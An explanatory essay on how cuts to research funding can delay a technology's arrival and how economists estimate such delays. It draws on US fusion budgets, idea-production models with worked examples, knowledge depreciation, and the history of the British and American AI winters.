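# Whether Withdrawing Research Funding Delays Technology, and How the Delay Is Measured

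## What a delay is, and why it has to be estimated

Governments and other large funders sometimes cut funding for a whole field of research and restore it years later. This happened to artificial intelligence in the "AI winters", and also to nuclear fusion and stem cell research. Economists, historians and policy analysts have asked whether such cuts make a technology arrive later, and by how many years. To answer, they have to compare what happened with what would have happened had the money continued.

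Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy, and the US government has paid for research on it since 1951. In the mid-1970s the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) ran the programme. ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) had a reference case in which a first demonstration reactor would start up in 1998, within a range of 1993 to 2005, at a total cost of about $15 billion in 1978 dollars. ERDA warned that on the slowest of the plan's five funding paths, a practical fusion power system "might never be built".

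Rowberg (2000), in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, recounts that the rapid growth of the fusion budget in the 1970s stopped in the early 1980s, that funding fell substantially between fiscal years 1985 and 1988, and that Congress made another deep cut for fiscal 1996. Rowberg puts that last cut at 40%, while the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported a fall from $372.6 million to $244.1 million, which is 34.5%. There is still no fusion power plant. *Global Fusion Energy Trends* (2026), a survey by the European Union's agency Fusion for Energy, counts 42 active fusion devices in China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US, none of which combines high fusion performance with the duration, repeatability and supporting technology that a power plant needs.

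The missing money may not explain the whole wait. ERDA's planners listed physics and engineering results alongside funding among the things that would determine the pace. Even on the reference path, which assumed ample funds, they thought that postponing one choice of reactor design from 1979 to 1983 could delay the demonstration reactor from 1998 to 2004. The dates also came from the division that would have spent the money, so they are weak evidence of what full funding would have achieved.

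### Arrival, delay and the counterfactual

A funding withdrawal, as the term is used here, is a large, deliberate cut by a major funder to a field's research money, whether or not other funders step in. Arrival is the date at which a technology first reaches a stated level of performance, cost or use. The counterfactual is what would have happened had the funder not made the cut. The delay is then a subtraction:

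delay = actual arrival date − arrival date in the counterfactual

If a technology arrived in 2020 and would have arrived in 2014 without the funding cut, the delay is six years. The 2014 date is a counterfactual. Frontier Economics' *Rapid Evidence Review of Counterfactual Methodologies to Evaluate Research & Innovation Programmes* (2024), a study for the UK's main public research funder, explains that evaluators cannot observe a counterfactual and so have to estimate it.

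A missed schedule does not show when a technology would have arrived without funding cuts. Suppose that a fully funded US programme would have produced a fusion reactor in 2040, and that the actual programme produces one in 2045. The cuts then caused a delay of five years, even though the reactor arrives 47 years after the reference date set in 1976. Full funding might also have changed which designs were pursued, and extra money can go to the wrong one. The US Department of Energy's advisory board, ERAB (1986), warned that focusing too early on the conventional tokamak, the doughnut-shaped machine that led the field, might delay an attractive commercial reactor if another design turned out to be better.

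The size of a delay also depends on what counts as arrival. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), says usable fusion energy requires heating the fuel past its ignition point, keeping the reaction going until it releases more energy than it took to establish, and converting that energy into a useful form such as electricity. Any of these could reasonably count as the arrival of fusion, and a funding cut might delay one a good deal and another hardly at all.

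Research can produce publications and technical milestones without producing a product in use. US researchers have produced around 50,300 fusion publications, by Fusion for Energy's count. Fusion machines also continue to reach milestones. In February 2025 the French machine WEST held a plasma, the hot gas in which fusion takes place, for 1,337 seconds. But no commercial fusion plant supplies electricity. When Congress cut the US programme for fiscal 1996, Rowberg notes, it also told the Department of Energy to put more emphasis on plasma science. That kind of instruction could delay a power plant without much changing the number of papers. A drop in publications after a cut is therefore evidence that less research took place, but only indirect evidence about when a product will arrive.

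The work that the money would have paid for can be lost, postponed or moved. Work is lost when a team breaks up, its equipment is scrapped, and a later team has to learn the same things again or never tries. Work is postponed when the same people run the same experiment after the money returns. It moves when another funder or another country takes it on. If an experiment on which everything else in the field depends goes unfunded for five years, postponement delays the field by about five years. Loss delays it longer, because the successors have to rebuild what the first team knew. A move may delay it only by the months that the transfer takes. The gap may cause no delay if the field also needed something that was not yet available, such as a better magnet.

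### Why a simple comparison misleads

Comparing a field before and after a cut and attributing the difference to the lost funding goes wrong in several ways, and every method of measuring delay has to deal with them.

Funders often cut fields that are already stuck. Slow progress may then be the cause of the cut, and the years that follow might have been slow anyway. Jaffe (2002), in *Building Programme Evaluation into the Design of Public Research-Support Programmes*, describes the same problem for funded projects and calls it selectivity. Public money goes to proposals that reviewers expect to succeed, so their later success partly reflects the reviewers' judgement. Cuts fall on the projects expected to do worst. If an agency drops the least promising of ten projects and that project then produces little, the cause could be the lost money or the weakness the agency had already seen. This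 doubt is especially strong for the AI winters.

The fusion cuts had mixed causes. Rowberg finds in the congressional record persistent uncertainty about how long fusion would take, pressure on the federal budget, and changes in the nation's energy situation. The U.S. Department of Energy (1985) attributed its change of priorities to new energy and economic circumstances. A cut with a cause outside the laboratory is more informative, because the state of the physics did not trigger it. But the outside cause can also delay the technology separately from the cut. If people see less need for a new source of energy, utilities may be slower to buy one, and the product would then arrive later even with the research budget intact. Slow progress does not always lead to cuts. When the House Committee on Appropriations considered the fiscal 1972 budget, it complained of the slow pace of fusion research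 and asked for more emphasis on it.

Other funders may step in. Jaffe uses "additivity" for the question of whether public money raises total spending on research or merely displaces money from elsewhere. The same question applies to a withdrawal. Suppose that a government provides 80 of the 100 units that a field spends each year and then halves its share, while companies and charities add 15 units of their own. The government's contribution has fallen by 50%, but the field's spending has fallen by 25%, so treating the government's cut as the field's loss would overstate it. The same method could understate the loss if private backers read the government's exit as a bad sign and leave too.

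Private investment makes up a large share of US fusion funding, so the federal budget alone does not show how much the field receives. The federal programme had a budget of $790 million in fiscal 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy*. US fusion companies raised €2.41 billion in private capital between 2022 and 2025, according to Fusion for Energy, about a third of all the US fusion funding that the agency identified for those years. Individual laboratories and firms also often draw on several programmes at once, which, as Frontier Economics points out, makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one of them.

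Research also continues abroad. ERDA estimated in 1976 that the United States accounted for about one-third of the world's fusion effort, measured in working years, so a complete American halt would have left the other two-thirds in place. Of the foreign machines ERDA listed at the time, the European JET went on to set records for fusion energy, and an upgraded version of the Japanese JT-60 set records for the "triple product" of a plasma's density, temperature and confinement time. A country that cuts funding can thus lose its lead without much changing when the technology first works somewhere in the world. Anyone estimating a delay has to specify whether it refers to arrival in one country or in the world.

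The funding cuts people remember mostly involve technologies that eventually arrived. Suppose ten fields lose their funding, and seven recover and deliver a product while three disappear. A historian who studies the seven will conclude that cuts delay technology by only a few years. The three that disappeared might be the fields the cuts harmed most, or dead ends that no budget would have saved, and studying the seven won't show which. Averages are also a poor guide because, as Frontier Economics observes, many research projects fail while a small number succeed greatly. Fusion is an exception because it is well remembered but has not arrived. Its delay can't be calculated, because we know neither when it will arrive nor when it would have arrived without the cuts.

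### Natural experiments and difference-in-differences

Some of these problems shrink when researchers lose funding by chance, or nearly so. A natural experiment is an event outside researchers' control that cuts funding for some of them and spares comparable others. If the reason for the cut is unrelated to the quality of the work, the researchers who kept their funding show roughly how the others would have done without the cut.

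Researchers usually make the comparison with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in an unaffected one. It was the most common method among the research and innovation evaluations in the Frontier Economics review. In an invented example, a court ruling stops the grants of one group of laboratories but not those of a similar group.

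| | Papers a year before | Papers a year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories that lost grants | 20 | 14 | −6 |
| Laboratories that kept grants | 18 | 21 | +3 |

Laboratories that lost their grants went on to publish six fewer papers a year than before. Those that kept their grants published three more, and the others would presumably have done the same with continued funding. The difference-in-differences estimate of the effect is therefore −6 − 3 = −9 papers a year, compared with −6 from a simple before-and-after comparison.

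The method depends on the assumption of parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the ruling. Evaluators can check whether the groups moved together before the ruling, but they cannot check what the affected group would have done afterwards without it.

The comparison group may also feel the effects of the cut. *Do Subsidies to Commercial R&D Reduce Market Failures?*, a review of studies of government support for company research, points out that a subsidy can affect firms that did not receive it, through spillovers. Suppose two of the three extra papers in the second row came from scientists who had left the laboratories in the first. Ordinary growth would then be only one paper a year. The affected laboratories would have lost seven papers relative to their counterfactual, the others would have gained two, and the field as a whole would have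 lost five. The estimate of nine treats the papers that moved as lost.

Awarding funding by lottery removes the selection problem, but funders seldom do it. Frontier Economics searched for randomised evaluations of research and innovation programmes and found only one, of a British scheme that gave small firms vouchers worth up to £5,000 between 2012 and 2016. Firms that won a voucher were more likely to obtain outside funding for innovation later. The evaluators found no long-term effect on patents, but they surveyed firms only one and two years after the award, which is short for any research and far too short for a technology that takes decades.

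Good study design helps least with effects that appear long after a funding decision. Jaffe considers the long-term effects of research programmes inherently difficult to measure and to attribute to a particular programme. The cumulative nature of innovation adds to the difficulty (Jaffe, 2006). Later work builds on earlier work, so a lost result can hold up projects the same funder never supported. And when a cut affects a whole field, there may be no comparable group that escaped it. Natural experiments therefore tend to give firm answers about researchers and papers over a few years, but estimating when a technology will arrive requires further assumptions.

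Researchers have therefore drawn on several kinds of evidence. Theory relates a cut in research effort to a change in the date a technology arrives. Archival records show how far money, staff and publications fell in the AI winters, and case histories follow particular technologies to their arrival. Analysts have also compared old schedules with outcomes and traced performance records across interruptions. Natural experiments compare researchers who lost funding with those who kept it, and other studies use grant data to link drugs and productivity to the research behind them. Surveys and forecasting models address a possible future fall in AI spending.

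## How a cut in effort changes an arrival date

Economists who study long-run growth describe research with an equation called the ideas production function. It relates the speed of progress to the amount of research under way and to what researchers already know. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed the version that became standard, because the earlier models predicted that growth would speed up as countries did more research, and the record of industrialised economies did not fit. Economists have since applied the equation to single technologies, including computing hardware and innovations in farming and medicine, as Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, note. It reads:

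dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^φ

- A is the stock of ideas or, for a single technology, a measure of performance such as the number of transistors on a chip.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A is growing at a given moment.
- R is research effort at that moment, for example the number of researchers at work.
- δ (delta) is a constant that converts effort into progress.
- λ (lambda) sets how much extra progress comes from extra effort at the same moment.
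- φ (phi) sets how existing knowledge affects the next discovery.

Doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5, perhaps because some of the new researchers duplicate others' work. A positive φ means that past discoveries make researchers more productive, which Jones (2004) calls "standing on shoulders" in *Growth and Ideas*. If φ is negative, each discovery makes the next one harder, just as each fish caught in a pond of 100 makes the next harder to catch.

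### From effort to a date

Dividing both sides by A^φ puts knowledge on one side and effort on the other:

A^(−φ) dA = δ · R^λ dt

Let the cut begin at time 0, when performance is A₀, and let the technology arrive at time T, when performance reaches A*. Integrating both sides between those dates gives:

(A*^(1−φ) − A₀^(1−φ)) / (1 − φ) = δ · ∫₀ᵀ R^λ dt

(If φ is exactly 1, the left side becomes ln(A*/A₀) and the rest of the argument stays the same.) The left side depends only on where the field starts, where it has to get to, and φ. A funding cut changes none of these. The technology therefore arrives when accumulated R^λ reaches a fixed threshold, K:

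∫₀ᵀ R^λ dt = K

With λ = 1, K is a quantity of work, such as a number of person-years. Calculating it from scratch would require δ and φ. But if we know when the technology would have arrived without the cut, K equals the total R^λ that would have accumulated by then, so the delay depends on λ but not on φ.

This helps because φ differs greatly between fields. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) puts it at about −2 for the US economy, assuming λ is 1. Jones's figures for Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, imply a φ of about 0.8. The same cut would delay two fields with these values equally if they had the same due date and the same path of effort. But the due date is a counterfactual, so researchers still have to estimate it by other means.

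### A worked example

Suppose a funder halves a field's research effort for six years, and the technology would otherwise have arrived 36 years after the cut began. Let λ be 1, and let one unit be a year's work at the field's pace when the cut began.

If effort would otherwise have been constant, the field would have done 36 units of work by year 36, so K is 36. With the cut, it does 3 units in the first six years and needs another 33. It finishes in year 39, three years late.

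Effort is often growing, though. Jones reports that by the end of a period of about 50 years, chipmakers needed 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s to keep Moore's law going, which is growth of about 6% a year. Take 7%, compounded continuously, so that effort in year t is e^(0.07t). Then:

K = (e^(0.07×36) − 1) / 0.07 = (12.43 − 1) / 0.07 = 163.3 units

In the first six years the field would have done (e^0.42 − 1) / 0.07 = 7.46 units. The cut removes half of that, or 3.73 units. If effort then returns to its old path, the field is still 3.73 units short in year 36. But by then it is doing 12.43 units a year, so it makes up the shortfall in 3.73 / 12.43 = 0.3 years, or less than four months.

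The same cut delays a technology longer if it is nearly ready. If this one had been due in year 12, the field would have been doing only 2.32 units a year by then, and the delay would have been about a year and a half.

Now suppose that the funder never reduces effort at all but freezes it for six years, after which it grows at 7% from the frozen level. The field does 6 units of work during the freeze and needs 157.3 more:

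years needed after the freeze = ln(1 + 0.07 × 157.3) / 0.07 = 35.5

The freeze delays the technology by 5.5 years, to year 41.5. No researcher loses a job, but the delay is many times longer than the 0.3 years caused by the halving, because the freeze moves all later growth back by six years. By year 36, the frozen field has done only 108 of the 163 units.

For a distant technology, the depth of a cut matters less than whether effort later returns to the level it would have reached without the cut. If the budget would have grown in the meantime, the field is still behind when funding returns to its level before the cut.

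The calculations so far have used λ = 1. The table adds the results for λ = 0.5.

| Path of effort | Delay if λ = 1 | Delay if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, except for a six-year halving | 3 years | 1.8 years |
| Growing 7% a year, with a six-year halving and a return to the old path | 0.3 years | 0.55 years |
| Six-year freeze, then 7% growth from the frozen level | 5.5 years | 4.2 years |

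With λ = 0.5, halving effort slows progress by only 29%, since the square root of 0.5 is 0.71. This shortens the delay when effort is otherwise constant. But when effort is growing and returns to its old path after the cut, the delay is longer, because the speed of progress grows at 3.5% a year instead of 7% and the field makes up the loss more slowly. The cut removes 1.96 units of progress, and by year 36 the field is adding 3.53 units a year, so catching up takes about 0.55 years.

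Nobody knows λ well. Sequeira and Neves (2020) did a meta-analysis, *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, because published results differed so much. Erdil and colleagues interpret the meta-analysis as showing fairly strong diminishing returns, which would put λ well below 1. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects estimates of the function's exponents from earlier studies, including values as low as 0.02 and as high as 1.44.

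If λ were 0, effort would have no effect on progress, and a cut would cause no delay. Erdil and colleagues argue that any serious measure of research effort should at least fit the data better than assuming λ is 0, but they find that often no available measure does. Fitting the equation to a typical performance record therefore can't give a reliable estimate of the delay. This isn't good evidence that research effort is useless, though. Effort and performance often rise together for decades, and it is hard to tell from two smooth upward curves whether one caused the other. The measure of effort may also be a bad one. If analysts count patents, for example, a change in patent law can alter the count without altering the amount of research, and the estimate of λ comes out too low.

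### When something outside the field sets the date

A technology may need an input that its own field does not produce, such as faster computers or a stronger material. It then arrives only when both the research and the input are ready.

Suppose again that the technology was due in year 36, but only because suitable hardware would not exist until then. With constant effort, the researchers would have finished their part in year 30. Halving their effort for six years moves that to year 33, which is still before the hardware arrives, so the technology is not delayed. If they would otherwise have finished in year 34, the same cut moves them to year 37 and delays the technology by one year rather than three, because they had two years to spare.

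An outside input of this kind is a variable missing from the equation. Erdil and colleagues give the example of software research, where progress may come from more programmers or from more computing power for their experiments. An analyst who counts only programmers will also credit them with the progress that came from computing power. New ideas can come from outside too. In Erdil and colleagues' record of the chess program Stockfish from 2013 to 2024, efficiency rises gradually except for a jump in 2020, when the developers introduced methods based on neural networks. Neural networks come from a much wider field than computer chess, so cutting effort on Stockfish some years earlier might have slowed the gradual gains without changing the date of the jump.

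Even listing the relevant research can be hard. Erdil and colleagues quote Bloom and co-authors, who gave up on studying the falling price of light because they did not know how to add up the research behind electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, which had all contributed to the fall.

An outside input is unaffected by a cut only if somebody continues to pay for it. The 18-fold rise in research effort behind Moore's law came from companies such as Intel, Samsung and TSMC. Withdrawing funding from a field that depends on chips would not have reduced that effort, but a general collapse in spending on electronics would have. If the input keeps improving during the cut, researchers may progress unusually fast when they return, a possibility known as overhang.

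Researchers can test whether an outside input, such as faster hardware, set the arrival date by running an old method with the new input. If a design from before the cut works well on later hardware, the hardware was probably the obstacle. If the old design still fails, the field also needed more research, and the cut may have delayed the technology. If several separate groups succeeded soon after the hardware became available, that would also suggest that hardware was the obstacle.

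### Forgetting

A field loses know-how when its teams break up, which economists call knowledge depreciation. The ideas production function omits this loss. In the function, the stock of knowledge, A, never falls, so a field that stops work for ten years resumes with everything it knew before.

In *Sources and Consequences of Knowledge Depreciation*, Grubler and Nemet (2012) reviewed estimates of how fast knowledge depreciates. In industries comparable to energy, where research matters, typical rates were 10% to 40% a year. The estimate was about 30% for solar panels in Japan and about 10% for American wind turbines. At 30% a year, less than 5% of a stock of knowledge would remain after ten years without new research.

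These rates should not be applied directly to a field that has lost its funding, because they combine two processes. Know-how disappears when the people who hold it leave, and it becomes obsolete when somebody finds a better method. A funding cut makes the first worse but may slow the second, since fewer people are looking for better methods. A researcher who returns after ten years also loses little by forgetting a technique that nobody uses any more. The figure for wind turbines comes from patent citations, so it mostly reflects obsolescence, because a patent preserves the invention on paper even if its inventors leave. Grubler and Nemet knew of no study that had separated the two processes.

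Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar airliner is a clear example of forgetting in manufacturing. Lockheed stopped production for a long period and dismissed the plant's entire staff, including the managers. When production resumed, the aircraft cost much more to build than before, and the cost did not fall again with experience, as costs normally do. Research may lose less knowledge during such a gap, because scientists publish results and keep records. Records helped in the case of solar thermal power in California. For 15 years nobody built a new commercial plant, the US research programme almost disappeared and the original builder went bankrupt. But national laboratories had studied the existing plants carefully, and their reports preserved much of the knowledge of how to design, build and run them.

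Grubler and Nemet also calculated how much knowledge nuclear energy research might have lost through uneven funding. The member countries of the International Energy Agency spent $236 billion (in 2007 dollars) on fission and fusion research between 1974 and 2007. Assuming that knowledge depreciates by 20% a year, $22 billion worth remained in 2007, or 9% of the spending. For energy efficiency, where spending had been smaller but steadier, 18% remained. They conclude that a stable budget matters at least as much as a large one. By their calculation, a nuclear budget that started at $1.4 billion and grew by 4% a year would have left the same $22 billion worth of knowledge for a total of only $100 billion.

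This calculation is weaker evidence about arrival dates than it looks. At a depreciation rate of 20% a year, less than 1% of the money spent in 1980 still counts in 2007. The method therefore gives more weight to late spending, which makes up most of a small budget that grows for 33 years. With that budget, nuclear researchers would have known much less in the 1980s than under a large programme, which might have reached some of its milestones in that decade.

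Forgetting adds to the work that remains. Suppose the field in the worked example loses knowledge that took 5 units of effort to acquire, and relearning it takes as much. With constant effort, the delay rises from three years to eight. If effort grows at 7% and returns to its old path, the delay rises from 0.3 years to only 0.7, because the larger workforce of later decades relearns the material quickly. Historians could detect forgetting by looking for new teams that repeat their predecessors' experiments, or that need more time or money for a task the field had already mastered.

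### Scientists who leave for good

When a scientist leaves, the field also loses their future work and the work of students they would have trained. Effort may therefore stay below its old path after the money returns, even if nothing is forgotten.

A small lasting shortfall can delay a technology more than a deep temporary one. If the field whose effort grows at 7% recovers to only 90% of its old path after the six-year halving and stays there, the delay is 1.6 years instead of 0.3. The missing 10% is a small loss in any one year, but it continues through the decades in which the field does most of its work.

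Staff lists and publication records can show whether particular people came back. Headcounts of students and new doctorates also matter, because enough newcomers can replace the people a field lost. The field's size has to be compared with the number of researchers it would have had by then without the cut, which is another counterfactual.

### Abrupt changes in the budget

Money and effort often don't change together, although the example so far has assumed they do. Economists call the difference adjustment costs.

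Some of a laboratory's expenses stay fixed when its funding is cut. If a laboratory with a budget of 100 spends 40 on buildings, maintenance and safety, and 60 on experiments, halving the budget leaves only 10 for experiments, a fall of 83%. Over six years, a field made up of such laboratories would do one year's work at the original rate, instead of the three it would do if experimental work had only halved. If effort would otherwise have stayed constant, the delay would be five years. Announcing the cut in advance would give the laboratories time to close a building or share a machine, and so protect more of the experiments.

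When effort is restored, money can return faster than people can. The delay of 0.3 years depends on effort doubling overnight at the end of year six. The US government did something similar, but more gradually, when it doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research, under Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush. According to *Be Careful What You Wish For*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the extra money brought no obvious surge in first-rate work. The doubling also made some existing problems worse, especially for younger researchers, and the harm began to show as soon as it ended. Universities had hired many young scientists during the boom, who then needed grants from a budget that was no longer growing as fast.

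The NIH is an imperfect guide to how a field recovers from a cut because it had no idle laboratories to reopen, whereas a field that has recently lost money may have trained people ready to return. The judgement about research quality also does not compare the research with what the NIH would have produced on a steadier budget. Still, the episode is a reason to doubt that doubling the money doubles the research. Erdil and colleagues explain more generally that when a field already spends a great deal, extra money partly raises prices and wages, and the additional researchers may be less productive than the existing ones.

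If effort returned to its old path in equal steps over four years, the delay would rise from three years to four in the constant-effort case and from 0.3 years to 0.4 in the growing field. Analysts could detect such a slow recovery in payrolls and laboratory logs. If a budget doubles while the number of researchers rises by a third and their pay rises sharply, much of the added money has not yet increased research effort.

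### Steps that must follow one another

Some research cannot go faster however many people work on it. An engineer who needs to know how a material behaves after ten years of radiation may have to wait ten years. Erdil and colleagues associate a low λ with effort that is hard to carry out in parallel. A large enough workforce can still catch up when λ is low, but it cannot shorten a test with a fixed duration.

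The delay then depends on whether the cut interrupts the slowest chain of steps, not on how much money the funder saves. Suppose the 36 years consist of tests that must be done one after another. If the funder stops the current test for six years and the laboratory later resumes it where it left off, the technology arrives six years late, even if the budget is ten times larger afterwards. If the funder keeps the test going and halves everything else, there may be no delay, provided the other work is ready when the tests finish.

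Project records can show which of these happened if they give the date each step began and what held it up. Comparing well-funded years with poorly funded ones also helps. If a step takes just as long when money is plentiful, more funding would not have brought it forward.

### Dropping a poor approach

A cut may even bring a technology forward. The threshold K depends on how researchers try to reach the goal, and another approach may require less work. Suppose the constant-effort field needs 36 units with its established design but only 30 with a rival. The funder halves the budget for six years, and the researchers who remain switch to the rival design. They do 3 units during the cut and the other 27 at full effort, and finish in year 33. If they would otherwise have stayed with the established design, the delay is minus three years.

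Superphénix, France's commercial-size fast breeder reactor, was a nuclear reactor designed to produce more fuel than it consumed. Its builders completed it in 1985, but it did not reach full capacity until 1996 and shut down permanently in 1998. Grubler and Nemet blame a basic flaw in the design, its use of highly corrosive liquid sodium as a coolant, and say that the programme tried to scale up too early. French public spending on breeder research fell by 40% to 60% a year in the late 1980s. More money for the same design might have bought little, so stopping may have been sensible. But the cut could have brought a better reactor forward only if the engineers and the money went to a better design, and the history of Superphénix alone does not show that they did.

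The cut may have helped if researchers moved from the abandoned approach into early work on the one that succeeded, and if funders had been refusing to support that work before the cut. A country that kept funding the old approach would be a useful comparison, particularly if it reached the same goal later.

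## The AI winters: how far money, people and publications fell

How long a funding cut delays a technology depends on how far research effort falls and whether it recovers. Popular accounts of artificial intelligence describe two collapses, which Wikipedia dates to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993. The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2023) that only the later one happened.

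The term "AI winter" dates from between the two winters, and Haigh describes its origin in a sequel, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM. In 1984, when money for AI was plentiful, the Yale professor Drew McDermott asked a conference to imagine that the big government programmes failed, every start-up closed and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He said some people called this the "AI winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war.

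### The Lighthill report

The University of Edinburgh was the most important British centre for AI in the 1960s. Donald Michie started a small research group there in 1963. It grew into the Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception with the help of a large grant from the Science Research Council (SRC), which funded university science for the government. By 1973 Edinburgh's researchers had built FREDDY II, a robot that could assemble objects from a heap of parts.

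The SRC asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician who did not work on AI, to review the field. He submitted his survey in 1972, and the SRC published it with replies from other scientists as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland et al., 1973).

Lighthill divided AI into three categories. Category A, advanced automation, covered machines meant to replace people at specific tasks, such as reading printed characters. Category C covered computer models of the brain and nervous system. Category B, the "bridge" between the two, consisted mainly of building robots that imitated human abilities, usually in a miniature world such as a chessboard or a table of coloured blocks. Lighthill thought A and C had clear aims and some respectable results, but he found progress in B so discouraging that he doubted whether AI was a coherent field.

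Lighthill blamed many of the disappointments on the combinatorial explosion. As a problem grows, a program that searches through possible sequences of actions has to consider vastly more of them. With ten options at every step, there are 100,000 sequences of five steps and ten billion of ten. A computer that is ten times faster can search only one step further. He thought programs worked only when people gave them a great deal of detailed knowledge about a narrow problem. His example of success was DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements.

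According to Lighthill, most AI researchers were disappointed by what the field had achieved in 25 years. If so, the SRC was cutting a field that was already stuck. But Lighthill was an outsider who made this judgement after a short study. His expenses claim was for 39 days of work (Agar 2020, *What is science for*, footnotes). Michie complained for years that Lighthill was unqualified and had consulted too few experts abroad.

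*Lighthill 17 years on* (Lam, 1990) checked Lighthill's survey against later developments and concluded that Lighthill had probably got more right than wrong. Lam also anticipated the objection that the survey was partly self-fulfilling, since some of the work Lighthill doubted might have advanced further if funders had not followed his advice. We therefore can't infer from Lighthill's accuracy that the cut was harmless.

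Accounts differ on why the SRC wanted a review. Lighthill wrote that the council was receiving more and more applications for AI research and wanted an independent view. Jim Howe, who led one of Edinburgh's research groups at the time, says in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007) that the SRC wanted the review because it had learned of the quarrels among the senior staff there. The Royal Society's archivist, Bushell, adds in *Brain boxes* (2025) that the council doubted whether British AI was delivering what researchers had promised. The council also worried about the cost of the American computers that Edinburgh and Sussex, the other main centre, wanted to buy.

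Haigh goes further, saying that the SRC commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Agar also finds that the council gave Lighthill some initial direction. If Haigh is right, Michie might have lost his funding even without the report. The quarrels make the effect of the money harder to isolate, because they could have slowed research at Edinburgh whatever the SRC decided.

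### What Edinburgh lost and what Alvey restored

Funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly after the report, according to Bushell. Howe describes a massive, decade-long loss of confidence in AI among the country's academic establishment. Neither gives the sums involved.

Part of the loss may have come from committees refusing individual grants, which would not appear as a single cut in any budget. Lam, a former civil servant who had sat on a government research board, compares it to a jury. Members often had no view of their own on a proposal and readily adopted a firm opinion if somebody offered one. He thinks the report's reputation for hostility to AI tipped undecided committees against the field, and that its effect was strongest on the many people who had not read it.

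The changes in staff and organisation are easier to follow. In 1974 a university committee recommended that Edinburgh keep its AI research but reorganise it. The university put most of the work into a new Department of Artificial Intelligence and gave Michie a separate unit. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, one of the founders, moved to Sussex, where he worked on computer vision. Another founder, Richard Gregory, had already moved to Bristol in 1970 with Medical Research Council funding. In 1979 two of the new department's researchers, Rod Burstall and Gordon Plotkin, moved to computer science at Edinburgh. All these people continued to do research. Others may have left the country, since Michie, in a comment on *Lighthill 17 years on*, referred to "those who stayed in Britain" through the winter.

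The new department was productive. David Warren developed Edinburgh Prolog, a programming language that strongly influenced Japan's national computing programme in the 1980s. Alan Bundy worked on programs that controlled their own search for solutions to mathematical problems. The department began teaching undergraduates in 1974. But Howe does not list robotics among the subjects that dominated its research over the next decade, although FREDDY II had been one of Edinburgh's main achievements. An Intelligent Robotics Group appears in his account only after 1983. The withdrawal may therefore have interrupted robotics for about ten years while automated reasoning continued.

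In October 1982 two government advisers, Roger Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer, recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, as Agar records. Needham had supported Lighthill's conclusions in 1973. Lighthill replied that the reorganisation after his report had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish. He had an interest in saying so, though the department's record partly supports him. But the advice to upgrade suggests that the department was short of people and equipment.

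Funding returned in 1983, when the government launched the Alvey Programme to support joint research in information technology by companies and universities. Lam attributes the revival mainly to Japan's "Fifth Generation" computing project, while Howe credits the first useful expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. British researchers had made the revival easier by renaming their field. According to the University of Manchester's *To every thing there is a season* (2018), a group of leading academics adopted the term "intelligent knowledge-based systems" to avoid any association with the Lighthill report.

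With the help of Alvey and related schemes, Edinburgh's AI department grew from 4 academic staff to 15. Alvey's official reviewer estimated that the programme's knowledge-based systems part had added 150 or 200 professional staff to academic AI across the country. These numbers measure the recovery better than the fall. Howe does not say how many academics Edinburgh had before 1973, or how many it would have had by 1983 if the SRC had kept paying. The growth shows that the department could recruit quickly once it had money. It had trained postgraduates throughout the lean years, which probably helped.

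### The United States in the 1970s

American AI depended heavily on the Department of Defense's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). In the 1960s ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, and most of the money went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Stanford. It funded groups it knew well, without holding formal competitions or requiring specific results. Haigh explains that AI was unusually vulnerable to a change of policy because its researchers needed expensive computers and had no products to attract other backers. American funding for machine translation had already collapsed after a critical official report in 1966.

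Then, in 1973 by Haigh's dating, Congress prohibited ARPA from funding work that was not directly related to military needs. The Vietnam War had made legislators worry that the armed forces had too much power over university research. ARPA became DARPA, the D standing for "Defense". Its grants now required a more direct military justification and came with more conditions. Responsibility for basic research shifted towards the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency.

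The new rule changed what the money could pay for, and a laboratory could presumably keep its grant if it found a military use for its work. Haigh gives no figures for DARPA's AI budget in these years, so his account does not show how much the leading laboratories lost. In the one case he mentions, the researcher Peter Hart moved from robotics to expert systems when ARPA's money for a robot project at the research institute SRI ran out. Hart became known for PROSPECTOR, which applied geological knowledge, and later ran an AI laboratory for the company Schlumberger.

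The new rule applied to everything ARPA funded and was not caused by slow progress in AI. Its effects should therefore be easier to interpret than those of the Lighthill report, which combined a funding cut with a judgment of the research.

Some British researchers blame Lighthill for the American decline as well. Bundy (2019), in *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence*, says Lighthill's report drastically reduced AI funding across the world. Bundy had arrived at Edinburgh in 1971, so he witnessed what happened there but not the decisions in Washington. Howe thinks the loss of confidence was smaller in the United States. Haigh puts the American law and the report's publication in the same year, so timing alone cannot separate their effects.

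### Did the first winter happen?

Haigh's main evidence against a first winter is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Its membership grew by roughly 19% a year before the supposed winter and by more than 20% a year during it. The ACM grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, so its growth alone does not explain SIGART's.

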